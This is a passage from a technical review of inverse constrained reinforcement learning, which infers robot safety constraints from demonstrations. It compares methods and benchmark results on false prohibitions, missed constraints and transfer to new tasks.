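Restricting the class of constraints excludes complicated ones. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists interpretability as another form of regularization, for example by requiring that the cost have a physical meaning. But which constraint is learned from the class still depends on the objective. Zhang and colleagues gave two methods the same family of constraints, in which the only unknown was the position of a wall whose true position was −3. With the half-cheetah, their method put the wall at −2.98, while an offline ICRL method put it at −1.23, which forbids safe ground. With the ant, their method put it at −2.05, while the offline ICRL method put it at −3.99, which permits unsafe ground.

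Soft budgets allow the demonstrators some cost on average. Gaurav and colleagues maximize the cost of the learner's past policies while keeping the demonstrators' average cost within the budget. This suits demonstrators who follow an average limit, but it doesn't limit how much the network forbids outside the demonstrations. To speed up learning, they also use a density model to give more weight to trips unlike the demonstrations, which again pushes the network to forbid unfamiliar behavior. They report only a minor improvement from this weighting.

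The activity term appears in the counterfactual method of Zhang and colleagues. The method uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which the best solution to a constrained problem must satisfy. In their convention, the learned function is negative where behaviour is permitted and zero at the limit. A network could assign very negative values to every demonstrated step, which would place the limit far from all of them. The activity term penalizes the size of these values and so pulls the limit towards the demonstrations. It therefore does more to prevent missed constraints than to prevent false prohibitions.

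### Testing against known constraints

Human drivers' true constraints are unknown, so nobody can directly check a constraint learned from their driving. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark with constraints they chose themselves and trained expert agents to obey them. The benchmark includes four seven-by-seven grid maps, on which they compared the learned constraint with the true one square by square.

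Three of the four algorithms they tested, including VICRL and their version of Anwar and colleagues' method, learned policies that matched the expert's well. But the learned constraints differed considerably from the true ones, and in most settings they were larger. The researchers concluded that the size penalties in these two methods had limited effect. The earlier calculation would predict this result for a penalty that does little to keep undemonstrated squares from being forbidden.

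In the benchmark's continuous tasks, the same two methods often broke the rules. The table shows the percentage of test runs with a violation.

| Task | Anwar and colleagues' method | VICRL |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 40 | 0 |
| Ant | 0 | 2 |
| Pendulum | 73 | 39 |
| Walker | 19 | 7 |
| Swimmer | 88 | 59 |
| Highway, speed limit | 31 | 24 |
| Highway, distance to other cars | 41 | 31 |

The grid results don't imply that these methods are cautious, because a constraint that is too large in one place can be too small in another. The half-cheetah figure is surprising because Anwar and colleagues reported expert-level performance on nearly the same task. The difference may come from tuning or from the stricter measure, which counts a run as unsafe after a single violation.

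The graded scores have one advantage over the greedy search, which can't infer a rule if even one demonstration breaks it. In the half-cheetah task, Liu and colleagues mixed violations into 20, 50 or 80 percent of the demonstrations. Performance fell as the share rose, but Anwar and colleagues' method was the most robust of the four, with a sharp drop only at 80 percent.

### Why matching the expert is not enough

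Once the learner behaves like the demonstrators, the gradient stops changing the scores, whatever the rest of the constraint looks like. Suppose an expert's path covers 15 squares of a seven-by-seven grid, and four forbidden squares are enough to explain its detours. Each of the other 30 squares can be forbidden or permitted without changing the best path. A perfect optimizer would therefore behave the same way under 2³⁰ (more than a billion) different constraints, and only the one that forbids just those four squares is minimal.

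Training can push the learner towards larger constraints. An untrained policy visits many places, and the network lowers their scores. Later policies stop going there. The penalty covers only demonstrated and currently sampled trips, so it no longer raises those scores. They may still change as the network adjusts to other data, but nothing specifically corrects them. The greedy search had a similar fault, since it never withdrew a prohibition that had become unnecessary.

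Gaurav and colleagues scored behaviour by comparing the learner's visits with the expert's, and separately measured the error in the learned constraint. Lower is better for both. On one of their grids, their method and a baseline based on imitation learning had almost the same behaviour scores (1.26 and 1.29), but their constraint errors were 0.04 and 0.25. The agents' behaviour alone would have given little reason to prefer one constraint over the other.

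The difference matters when the task changes, as in Kim and colleagues' maze, where false walls covered most of the goals.

### Doing without the constrained training loop

Most neural methods solve three nested problems, because they have to find a constraint, a multiplier for its cost and a policy. In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth prove that the multiplier is unnecessary if the network can produce costs of any size. Multiplying a cost by λ just gives another cost that the network could have learned directly. The problem then reduces to

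$$\max_{c}\ \min_{\pi}\ J(\pi_E,\,r-c)-J(\pi,\,r-c)$$

where J is the expected total of its second argument under a policy and π_E is the expert's policy. This is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, except that the reward r is known and only the cost c needs to be learned.

Hugessen and colleagues tested this on the benchmark's five simulated robots. A basic version had fewer violations than Anwar and colleagues' method, with similar or better reward. Three modifications made the advantage in reward clearer. Hugessen and colleagues do not conclude that the simpler approach is always better, because they also used a different algorithm to train the policy and results varied a lot between runs.

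The most helpful modification was replacing a fixed clipping range for the cost with an L2 penalty, which adds the square of the learned cost on expert data to the training loss. This raised reward substantially, and the small increase in violations was not statistically significant. Unlike the penalty used by Anwar and colleagues, this one does not apply to the learner's own trips, so costs can grow freely wherever the expert did not go. Leaving out the penalty on the learner's trips makes training easier, but it was the only term meant to discourage forbidding what the expert had not demonstrated.

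A learned cost can still constrain an agent on a new task, where the agent must find a new multiplier. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also examines whether rewards can carry information about constraints, and finds a trade-off between reducing complexity and generalizing well.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

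All these methods require someone to choose a weight, a prior or a budget, and safe demonstrations give little guidance on that choice. Choosing the weight by maximum likelihood doesn't work, because the likelihood is highest when there is no penalty. If the network forbids something in demonstrations held out for testing, the penalty is probably too weak. But this test can't detect a penalty that is too strong, because a network that permits everything passes it perfectly.

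The designer can also raise the weight until the learner starts taking trips that the demonstrators avoided. This would show that the bridge must stay forbidden, since a learner allowed to cross it would do so. It would not help with the hill path, because a learner that optimizes well has no reason to take it. It also would not determine how far permission should extend beyond a car's last recorded position, where there could be more tarmac or a ditch.

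A few labelled violations would narrow the choice, but safe demonstrations contain none. Researchers can check their settings in simulators because they wrote the rules. Baert and colleagues varied the weight on policy entropy in five simulated tasks and found that it strongly affected both reward and safety. The swimmer broke the rule in 33 percent of steps at a weight of 0.00001, 0.2 percent at 0.0001 and 12 percent at 0.001. The pendulum earned its highest reward at 0.001, while the half-cheetah did best at 0.0001. Baert and colleagues conclude that each environment needs its own value. A designer with only safe recordings could measure the reward at each setting but not the violations.

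Other researchers report similar difficulties. Gaurav and colleagues suspect that Anwar and colleagues' method needs careful tuning for each constraint, even within one environment. Hugessen and colleagues needed to tune only the learning rate of the constraint network, but did so separately for each task. Zhang and colleagues (2026) list the need for different loss weights in different environments as a limitation of their method.

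After training a network, the designer must still decide how low a score must be to count as a ban. In their maze tests, Zhang and colleagues used the same rule for every method, marking the 15 percent of the map with the highest learned costs as unsafe. This fairly compares where each method places the danger, but it fixes the size of the constraint in advance, so it can't show which method forbids too much.

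## Confident violations where the demonstrations are silent

Heavily penalizing the size of a constraint helps prevent false prohibitions but makes missed constraints more likely. Liu and colleagues explain that the minimal-constraint objective forbids only high-reward trajectories that the demonstrators did not take, so it allows anything they had little reason to do, whether or not it is safe.

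### How slowly absence becomes evidence

The chance that N independent demonstrators all avoid an open route is (1 − p)^N, where p is each one's chance of taking it. For the hill path, with p = 0.018, this chance is 83 percent with 10 demonstrators, 16 percent with 100, and about 1 percent with 250. The absence of hill trips is therefore very weak evidence that the path is closed when there are 10 demonstrators, and much stronger evidence when there are 250.

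How long this takes depends on how much worse the unused route is. The table assumes that only two routes are open.

| How much worse than the road | Share of travellers who would take it | Trips needed before total absence has a chance below 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent | 5 |
| 2 | 12 percent | 24 |
| 4 (the hill path) | 1.8 percent | 166 |
| 6 | 0.25 percent | 1,211 |
| 8 | 0.03 percent | 8,932 |

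Once the gap exceeds about 2, each extra unit multiplies the number of trips needed by roughly 2.7. Few datasets contain thousands of independent recordings of the same trip, so a very unattractive route can stay unexplored whether or not it is dangerous.

Scobee and Sastry's stopping rule ignores the number of demonstrations, so it discards even the evidence that accumulates across them. Over 250 trips, forbidding the hill path raises the total log-likelihood by 4.5 nats, making the recordings 93 times as probable. A learner that started with a 10 percent chance of a ban and applied Bayes' rule would now put it at 91 percent, but the greedy algorithm still leaves the path open.

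### Moving the goal

Suppose rocks do fall on the hill path, and the learner's next task is to reach a hut halfway up. The hill path has a reward of −4, and a safe track around the back has a reward of −9. The learned constraint forbids only the bridge, so the learner takes the hill path. Even a maximum-entropy agent, which sometimes picks lower-reward routes, would take it 99.3 percent of the time.

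The learner's constraint only lists what is forbidden, so the hill path has the same status as the road, which 250 people have used safely. The learner therefore has no basis for treating the path more cautiously. Local people would have gone around the back, but nobody recorded them going to the hut.

Anwar and colleagues introduce their method with a cartoon of two bridges. A lion occupies the bridge on the shorter route, so the expert takes the longer one, and a learner whose simulator contains no lion infers that it should avoid the shorter route. If the lion had been on the longer route instead, the expert would have taken the shorter one, just as if there were no lion. A learner that later had to take the longer route would then have had no warning of the lion.

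Yue and colleagues make this limit precise in a 2025 paper for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They apply the test from the earlier work by Yue, Li and Liu, in which a move that the expert never makes counts as a violation only if its reward advantage is positive, meaning that making it once and then following the expert would earn more. They prove that a learned hard constraint blocks every action in the overlap

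$$G=\{(s,a): A_{\text{old task}}(s,a)>0\}\ \cap\ \{(s,a): A_{\text{new task}}(s,a)>0\}$$

where A is the advantage over the expert in each task. The hill path was worse than the road by 4 on the old trip and is better than the track by 5 on the new one. It is therefore outside G, and the guarantee doesn't cover it. The theorem assumes that G isn't empty, but one shared hazard is enough to satisfy that assumption, however many others the new task makes attractive.

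### Comparing bans with reward corrections

The ICLR paper aims mainly to compare ICRL with inverse reward correction (IRC), a simpler approach that folds the constraint into the reward as a penalty. By the paper's bounds, ICRL needs 1/(1 − γ)² times as many samples as IRC, or about 11 times as many at the discount factor of 0.7 used in the grid tests.

The tradeoff with IRC is that a correction that keeps an agent out of a forbidden square in one environment may fail to do so in another. In a small example, an agent can go up through a forbidden square towards a reward of 10, or go right and take a longer, safe route. A correction of −3 on the forbidden square makes going up worth 1.9 and going right worth 2.4, so the agent goes right. In a new environment, the reward is 20 and some moves on the safe route are less reliable. With the same correction, going up is worth 6.8 and going right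 about 4.0, so the agent enters the forbidden square, which a ban would have prevented.

Yue and colleagues then tested both methods in four seven-by-seven grids. The methods learned from an expert in a version where the goal was worth 1 and moves were random 5 percent of the time. The researchers transferred the results to a version where the goal was worth 2, 7, 7 or 15, depending on the grid, and moves were random 10 percent of the time. Both methods were safe in the original grids. After the transfer, the IRC policies entered forbidden squares, while the ICRL policies became safe and earned about as much as the expert.

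They also tested a soft constraint on one grid, varying only the value of the goal:

| Value of the goal in the new environment | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRC | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| ICRL | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

The result was similar for the half-cheetah robot with its reward raised by 10 percent and noise added to its observations. IRC learned faster but broke the constraint after the transfer, and ICRL transferred better.

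These results are good evidence for using bans instead of penalties, but we can learn little from them about hazards like the falling rocks. The goal stayed in the same square in every grid, so the new reward mostly made the old temptations stronger. The learner also had more information than recordings provide, because it could ask what the expert would do in any square. A harder test would have moved the goal next to a forbidden square that the expert had never had a reason to approach.

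### Misjudging the temptation

The minimal rule also misses a constraint if the learner underestimates how attractive the forbidden option was. Suppose an outdated map gives the bridge a reward of −7 instead of −2. The bridge's expected share of trips falls from 88 percent to 4.7 percent, and forbidding it would gain only 0.048 nats per demonstration. This gain is below the threshold, so the greedy algorithm adds no constraint.

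The mistake is harmless while the agent plans with the same map, because the agent also considers the bridge slow. The violation happens when someone corrects the map but doesn't rerun the constraint inference. The agent then plans a fast route over the bridge, which the inferred constraints don't forbid.

Learning the reward from people already obeying the constraint can have the same effect. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) gives an example with two actions worth 0 and 2. A constraint limits the second action to 75 percent of choices. A maximum-entropy expert would otherwise choose it 88 percent of the time, so the expert chooses it 75 percent of the time. A learner that doesn't know about the constraint infers that the second action is worth only 1.1 more than the first, which fully explains the behaviour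 without a constraint. If a new task adds 1 to the value of the second action, the learner chooses it 89 percent of the time and violates the constraint.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, under their assumptions, a learned reward works for all nearby dynamics and any constraint limits only if it matches the true reward up to a constant. An active safety limit makes the true reward harder to identify because more rewards fit the same behaviour.

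Scobee and Sastry partly avoided this problem in the walking experiment by learning the reward from walks without the obstacle. But if one corner of the floor had been slippery all along, the inferred reward would have accounted for people avoiding it, and the method would never have identified the slippery patch as a constraint.

### Hazards behind other hazards

Learning one prohibition can also remove the evidence for another. Suppose the bridge is unsafe and the only road beyond it crosses an unstable quarry. Either danger would explain why nobody takes that route. If the learner bans the bridge, no permitted trip reaches the quarry, so banning the quarry as well would not explain the demonstrations any better.

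More demonstrations of the same trip can't fix this. The absence of hill trips gradually becomes evidence that the hills are forbidden, because some travellers would otherwise have gone there. But with the bridge closed, no traveller could have reached the quarry, so a million road trips provide no more evidence about it than one. Even a Bayesian learner that already knew about the bridge would keep its starting odds on whether the quarry is forbidden.

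The quarry matters once an agent starts a trip on the far bank, or once engineers repair the bridge and someone lifts the ban. In the walking experiment, the cells that the algorithm left open inside the obstacle are a milder case.

### Changed dynamics and inevitable failure

So far the agent has moved the same way as the demonstrators. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* examines what happens when it doesn't. The failure set contains the states where something has already gone wrong, such as a car touching a wall. The backward reachable tube also contains every state from which failure is inevitable. A car at 20 metres per second with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, so it is already inside the tube when it is 20 metres from the wall, even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

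The paper first proves that safe demonstrations can't distinguish the failure set from the tube. A driver who never hits the wall can't enter the tube, since entering it would lead to a collision. A driver who stays out of the tube also never hits the wall, because the tube includes the failure set. Avoiding the failure set and avoiding the tube therefore allow the same behaviour and have the same best policies.

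The second proof uses an idealized round of Kim and colleagues' game between a policy and a constraint. The learner starts with no constraint and a bonus for randomness, so it has some chance of reaching every state. The best classifier for separating its states from the expert's is

$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

where ρ is how often each of them visits state s. This cost is infinite wherever the expert never goes. The proof assumes that the expert is random enough to visit every state outside the tube, so the infinite region is exactly the tube.

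Assuming that the expert visits every safe state removes the problem's original difficulty. The formula also forbids any safe state the expert never visits, so the idealized learner is following the forbid-the-unseen rule under the assumption that every safe state has been seen. The paper acknowledges that such coverage is hard to guarantee and suggests combining demonstrations of many tasks. In its experiment, simulated cars drove around a circular obstacle in about 200 tasks. The learned constraint resembled the true tube for both an agile and a sluggish car, and was larger for the sluggish one. The paper attributes the remaining errors to places with few demonstrations.

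Because the tube depends on the vehicle, a constraint learned from a sluggish vehicle makes an agile one too cautious, as in the earlier example of the lorry and the small car. The paper also predicts excess caution when a sluggish vehicle uses a constraint learned from a moderately agile one, but this doesn't follow from its definitions. The sluggish vehicle's tube contains the other vehicle's tube, so any policy that keeps the sluggish vehicle safe already avoids both tubes.

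Neither direction causes a violation if the constraint is accurate and the agent plans far enough ahead. Suppose a lorry with half the car's braking power uses the constraint learned from the car. At 20 metres per second, the lorry needs 50 metres to stop. If it plans using a model of its own brakes, it starts braking early enough to stay out of the forbidden region. If it only checks whether its current state is forbidden, it continues at full speed until it is 25 metres from the wall and crashes.

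Soft constraints can fail even with good planning. Yue and colleagues describe a route through a square with a true cost of 1, where the limit is equivalent to 0.8 without discounting. A learned cost of 0.85 is also over the limit, so it explains the expert's detour just as well. If the new dynamics make the agent miss the square 10 percent of the time, the true expected cost is 0.9, which is still over the limit. But the learner calculates an expected cost of 0.765, which is under the limit, so it takes the route.

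*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* proposes learning a constraint from each of several vehicles and forbidding only the states that every learned constraint forbids. The combined constraint would then leave out states that are dangerous only for less agile vehicles. But it would also permit any real hazard that even one of the learned constraints had missed, so it could make the errors in this section more common. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) uses varied dynamics to learn rewards instead, and chooses where to request demonstrations so that fewer are needed.

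### Tests with new objects and starting points

In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, Jang, Song and Park (2023) trained simulated robots to carry an object on a tray without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. All 32 demonstrations used a bar-shaped object. The researchers then tested the learned constraints in 6,000 environments with three types of object, half of them with random start and goal positions.

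With the familiar object and similar positions, ICRL did about as well as Jang and colleagues' method or slightly worse. With new objects, ICRL's success rate dropped sharply. Jang and colleagues' method succeeded in up to 89.1 percent of runs and led ICRL by up to 72 percent. It splits the inferred reward into a task part and a remainder that serves as the constraint. Jang and colleagues suggest that the ICRL constraints still contained parts specific to the original task.

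Success required both reaching the goal and keeping the object upright, so the drop doesn't show how many failures were violations. In two other tasks, following a wall at a set distance and wiping a curved surface with enough force, ICRL violated the constraint more often than the new method. A baseline that kept each feature within its demonstrated range often reached the goal in these tasks but also had many violations, so staying within those ranges is evidently not enough to be safe.

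Zhang and colleagues measured violations directly in four simulated mazes. They gave each learned constraint to the same route planner and tested it from 20 safe starting points. The table gives the percentage of time spent in forbidden areas, followed by the total reward. ICSDICE, an earlier offline ICRL method, also received data from possibly unsafe policies.

| Maze | True constraint | ICSDICE | Zhang and colleagues |
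|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1.8 / −58.2 | 17.4 / −45.8 | 4.2 / −55.6 |
| Wide | 3.2 / −70.2 | 20.0 / −63.4 | 8.5 / −68.5 |
| Disk | 0 / −48.5 | 14.0 / −47.1 | 8.0 / −48.3 |
| Zigzag | 6.0 / −68.3 | 20.9 / −56.4 | 9.3 / −62.4 |

Even with the true constraint, the robot sometimes clipped a corner because it didn't follow its planned route exactly. More worryingly, the constraint with the most violations earned the highest reward in every maze, presumably because the robot took short cuts through forbidden areas. An engineer who saw only the rewards would have chosen the worst of the three constraints.

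### When a missed constraint is harmless

The minimal rule has a reasonable defence. An agent that has the demonstrators' goals and can move as they did has no more reason than they had to approach a hazard they ignored. If it always takes the best permitted route, it will stay off the hill until the path improves by more than 4 relative to the road.

The stopping threshold provides a safety margin. At a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm leaves an unused route open only if the gap is at least 2.25. A threshold of 0.01 raises this margin to 4.6, but the algorithm then also forbids the hill path after a single road trip, even in the region where the path is safe.

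The defence fails if the agent behaves randomly, as the model assumes the demonstrators do. A maximum-entropy agent with the same reward takes the open hill path on 1.8 percent of trips, so it has an 84 percent chance of taking it at least once in 100 trips. The demonstrators stayed safe because they knew about the rocks, but the agent has copied their randomness without that knowledge.

The incentives also have to match everywhere the agent might end up, including places it reaches by mistake. Suppose it takes a wrong turn and reaches the foot of the hill, where continuing over the top is quicker than going back. The agent continues, although a local traveller would turn round. Its goal and reward are still the same as on the recorded trips.

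People usually learn constraints to reuse them on other tasks, where the incentives will differ. A robot that only repeats the recorded trip is safe even if it hasn't learned to avoid the rocks, but it could make that trip by copying the recordings.

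## Evidence that separates the unseen from the forbidden

One more recording, of a local traveller going to the hut, could have kept the learner off the hill path. With rocks falling on the path, that traveller would have gone round the back, even though the hill path was better by 5. Under the maximum-entropy model, someone free to use the hill path would take it on 99.3 percent of such trips, so this one recording raises the log-likelihood of a ban by 5 nats. Matching that evidence on the original trip would take about 276 recordings of people using the road. If the path had been safe, the traveller would almost certainly have walked up it, and the recording would have refuted the ban.

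Evidence that separates the unseen from the forbidden can come from better options that people turned down during a recorded task, or from recordings of other tasks under the same constraint. Such evidence makes the gaps in the data smaller, so the learner's rule for filling them matters less.

### Searching for the options people turned down

Chou and colleagues' 2018 method searches for these options systematically. For each demonstration, it looks for other trajectories with the same start and goal that the vehicle could physically follow and that score better on the demonstrator's objective. It finds them by hit-and-run sampling, which starts from one such trajectory, changes it in a random direction by a random amount that keeps it better than the demonstration, and repeats. In the long run, the samples cover all the better trajectories evenly.

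The method then divides the space into cells and looks for a label O(z) for each cell z, with 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe, such that

$$\sum_{z\ \text{on a demonstration}}O(z)=0,\qquad \sum_{z\ \text{on a better trajectory}}O(z)\ \ge\ 1$$

Every demonstrated cell must be safe, and every better trajectory must contain at least one unsafe cell. Many labelings usually satisfy these conditions. To test whether a cell is unsafe in all of them, the method labels it safe and uses a solver to search for a labeling that still satisfies the conditions. If none exists, the cell is guaranteed to be unsafe.

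A five-by-five grid with a U-shaped obstacle shows how much the better trajectories add. The example starts with 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible constraints, and the table shows how many remain.

| Demonstrations | Using only the safe trips | Also using better trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

After four demonstrations, eight cells remain unvisited, which leaves 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of unsafe cells. The better trajectories prove that six of the eight are unsafe and that at least one of the other two is. No other trip could determine which of the two is unsafe, because no shorter path passes through just one of them.

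Even unlimited demonstrations can't prove that the middle of a large hazard is unsafe. To prove that one state is unsafe, the learner needs a better trajectory on which all the other states are known to be safe, so the unsafe state must be a single step from a safe one. Chou and colleagues prove that if the vehicle moves at most Δx per step, every state that the learner can prove unsafe lies within Δx of the hazard's boundary. For a circular hazard with a radius of 10 metres and steps of up to 1 metre, these states cover at most 19 percent of the area. If the vehicle moves continuously, the learner can prove only states on the boundary unsafe.

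This limit is less serious for an agent that moves in the same small steps, because it can't get deep into a hazard without first landing in the outer ring. A completely learned ring would keep it out, but in practice the ring has gaps. If the objective is to keep the path short, for example, the method can't prove anything about the cells along a long straight wall, since no shorter path touches only one of them.

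The result also depends on what the designer divides into cells. For a robot crossing hilly ground, the researchers divided the range of slopes, instead of the map, into cells and recovered the slope limit exactly from a single demonstration. The method scales poorly when the constraint depends on many quantities, because the number of cells grows too quickly.

### What the demonstrator wanted

The argument assumes that people would have taken a better option if it had been safe. If someone drives the long way round a block out of habit, the learner wrongly concludes that the short way is forbidden. In *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) assume only that no small safe change would improve the demonstration. They write this assumption as the KKT conditions and look for constraints under which every demonstration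 satisfies them. Their method can then classify a state as safe if every constraint that fits the demonstrations allows it, unsafe if every one forbids it, and uncertain otherwise.

The weaker assumption avoids the mistake about the driver, but it can support fewer conclusions. In a two-dimensional example, sampling better trajectories proved that part of a box-shaped obstacle was unsafe, but the KKT conditions could not show that any of it was unsafe, because a barrier with no thickness would have explained the same detours. With complicated dynamics, however, the KKT method revealed more about the constraint, because sampling found only a small fraction of the better trajectories.

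The 2020 paper also tests a learner that is unsure of the objective. With 20 unknown parameters that all penalized long paths, the learner still recovered the constraint completely. With only two unknown parameters that could be negative, it learned nothing, because a demonstrator who liked long paths would have made the same detours without any obstacle. A learner can therefore recover a constraint despite a lot of uncertainty about the objective, as long as no plausible motive, such as the unrecorded toll on the bridge, explains the detours without a constraint.

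### Generating alternatives from a learned model

Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), the 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues, combines the KKT conditions with a search for better alternatives. Unlike the two earlier methods, it doesn't require the dynamics to be known in advance.

CF-KKT learns a model of the dynamics from the demonstrations. It then takes a stretch of 24 recorded steps, adds random noise to the expert's actions in 64 different ways, and predicts where each altered version would lead. It gives each version the score

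$$\hat J=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}\,r(x_h,u_h)+\gamma^{H}\,\hat V(x_H)$$

where H is 24, x and u are the predicted states and actions, and V̂ estimates the reward still to come after the last step. Without V̂, speeding into a dead end could look like an improvement. If an altered version scores higher than the expert's own actions do in the same model, CF-KKT treats it as a violation. It trains a neural network to give the states in these versions positive values on average, which mark them as unsafe.

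Zhang and colleagues prove that an altered version with a higher score must break the constraint somewhere if the expert is optimal and the model and V̂ are exact. Since these conditions don't hold exactly in practice, they checked the versions that CF-KKT selected against the true constraints of five simulated robots. Between 92 and 100 percent of the selected versions violated the true constraint. The look-ahead was necessary for some robots. With the half-cheetah, no selected version broke the constraint on its first step, but 83 percent were breaking it by the last step.

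The researchers also trained separate networks, each with only one part of the method. The table shows the percentage of steps in a separate dataset, which included unsafe behaviour, that each network permitted.

| Robot and limit | Actually safe | Better alternatives only | KKT conditions only | Full CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 77 | 0 | 99 | 68 |
| Ant, joint speed | 63 | 0 | 89 | 53 |
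| Hopper, foot angle | 45 | 0 | 59 | 24 |
| Half-cheetah, position | 51 | 0 | 39 | 36 |
| Walker, speed | 26 | 0 | 69 | 20 |

A network trained only on the better alternatives forbade everything, because all its training examples were presumed unsafe. Under its constraints, the half-cheetah and the walker never broke a rule but earned almost no reward. A network trained only on the KKT conditions was too permissive for four of the five robots. The full method was closer to the true constraint on average, though it was too strict for every robot.

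CF-KKT also located unsafe areas better than the offline baselines. In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions as a fraction of the area of their union. The average was 0.71 for CF-KKT, 0.43 for ICSDICE and 0.38 for SMODICE, an adapted imitation method. Both baselines also received data that could contain violations.

With the five robots, CF-KKT had fewer violations than ICSDICE in every task. The reduction ranged from 35 percent for the half-cheetah (from 83 to 54 violating steps per thousand) to 97 percent for the speed-limited ant (from 88 to 3). The 97 percent figure is uncertain because ICSDICE's results for that ant varied widely between runs. CF-KKT learned its constraints from safe demonstrations alone, but the researchers trained the tested policies on a dataset that included unsafe behaviour, after removing the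 steps that the learned constraint marked as unsafe. A designer with only safe recordings would have to train the final policy in some other way.

The method also needs an accurate reward function. When the researchers replaced the true reward with a network trained to predict its values, the half-cheetah's violations rose from 54 to 134 per thousand steps. Training the network to match the reward's slope as well brought violations down to 51, but a designer who lacked the true reward would not have its slope either.

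CF-KKT would not have found the rocks on the hill path, because it searches for improvements close to the demonstrations, and the hill path is no improvement on the recorded trip.

### Many tasks under one constraint

A better alternative can only be evidence of danger. Demonstrations of another task can also show that an unvisited place is safe, and Kim and colleagues use them to correct their single-task game, which tends to forbid everything the expert did not do. In the multi-task game, each of the K tasks has its own reward and its own policy, but all the policies must obey the same constraint. The constraint player looks for the cost function c that maximizes

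$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J(\pi_k,c)-J(\pi_E^{k},c)\Big]$$

where π_k is the learner's policy for task k and π_E^k is the expert's. It may choose only cost functions under which every expert is safe. If an expert walks over the hill in one task, a hard ban on the hill path is therefore impossible in all of them. CoCoRL also depends on varied demonstrations, but it uses them only to widen the region it permits.

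Recovering the true constraint exactly would take very many tasks. If we describe each policy by how often it uses each state-action pair, the limit on total cost is a flat boundary in a space with one dimension per pair. Fixing that boundary takes as many independent points as there are dimensions, which means up to 648 experts for Scobee and Sastry's nine-by-nine grid. Each expert must be optimal, must be able to earn more without the constraint, and must not behave like a mixture of the others. The proof also assumes that each expert uses every available pair at least occasionally, which excludes absolute bans because no safe expert ever uses a forbidden pair.

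Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery too demanding and instead prove a result about new tasks. They assume that the old and new tasks are drawn at random from the same source. A constraint that would block the expert in at least one task out of ten then has at most a 0.9^K chance of being consistent with K recorded tasks. If there are 1,000 candidate constraints, 94 tasks are enough to rule out all those that are this strict, with 95 percent confidence. The full theorem also shows that, with enough tasks and training, the learner's policies are nearly as safe and successful as the experts', on average over new tasks.

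That average can hide a serious hazard that matters on only one trip in a thousand. The theorem also doesn't apply if the new task comes from a different source, for example when someone who has recorded only trips to town sends the robot to the hut.

### The ten-task maze

The maze experiment with the simulated four-legged robot shows what pooling tasks can achieve. Kim and colleagues trained one constraint on all ten tasks. They also trained ten separate constraints and combined them, either by averaging their outputs or by taking the highest output for each cell. The table counts the cells in the ten-by-ten maps they printed.

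| Constraint | Cells marked as wall | False walls | Goals blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| True maze | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on one task | 51 | 15 | 7 |
| Average of ten single-task constraints | 52 | 16 | 6 |
| Highest of ten single-task constraints | 69 | 33 | 10 |
| Trained on all ten tasks together | 36 | 0 | 0 |

The constraint trained on all ten tasks matches the true maze in every cell. None of the other constraints missed a real wall, so their only errors were forbidding open cells.

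Together, the separate constraint networks were trained on the same demonstrations, but each was trained only on those from its own task. A goal cell appears in the demonstrations of one task and is missing from those of the other nine. If those nine networks all mark it as a wall, the average does too, even though one expert has stood there safely. Taking the highest output is worse, because a single mistaken network can then forbid a cell in the combined constraint. Forbidding only the cells that all ten networks forbid would avoid this problem, but then a single network that missed a wall would remove that wall from the combined constraint.

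Training on all the tasks together combines the evidence before the network makes a decision. Kim and colleagues train their network to output 1 for states from the learner and −1 for states from the experts, and mark a cell as a wall if the output exceeds 0.5. If the learners visit a cell L times and the experts E times, the best output is

$$\frac{L-E}{L+E}$$

An ideal network therefore marks the cell as a wall only if the learners visit it more than three times as often as the experts. In a single task, E is zero for every cell off the expert's route, so one visit from the learner is enough to mark such a cell as a wall. With ten tasks, E is above zero for every cell that any of the experts used.

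The maze was a favourable test because its goals filled an entire column, which spread the routes across the open area on that side. In a building with rooms that no task required anyone to enter, the network would still have the original problem of distinguishing unvisited rooms from forbidden ones.

The method tolerates imperfect demonstrators better than the search for better trajectories does. In two single-task tests, Kim and colleagues added random noise to the experts' actions. The learner did not recover the exact constraint, but it earned more than the noisy experts and was about as safe. They also tested a version of Chou and colleagues' method, which learned a less accurate position limit and broke the true limit far more often than the expert. This comparison is not entirely fair to the older method, because the robot's runs were too long for hit-and-run sampling and the researchers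 had to replace it with a search over policies.

### Choosing tasks that test the constraint

Repeating the same trip adds little of this evidence. A new task is useful if it changes which options are attractive, so that an expert either uses a place nobody had visited or gives up something valuable to avoid it. For example, a trip that starts on the far bank would provide evidence about the quarry that more road trips would not.

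*DEMONSTRATE* (2025), which describes a system for controlling robots through language, builds this contrast into its data collection. The unsafe region affects the best path in half of the demonstrations for each example task and does not affect it in the other half. The unaffected demonstrations can help show what the demonstrator wants, and the affected ones show what the demonstrator gives up to stay safe. Scobee and Sastry's volunteers provided a similar contrast by walking across the room with and without the obstacle.

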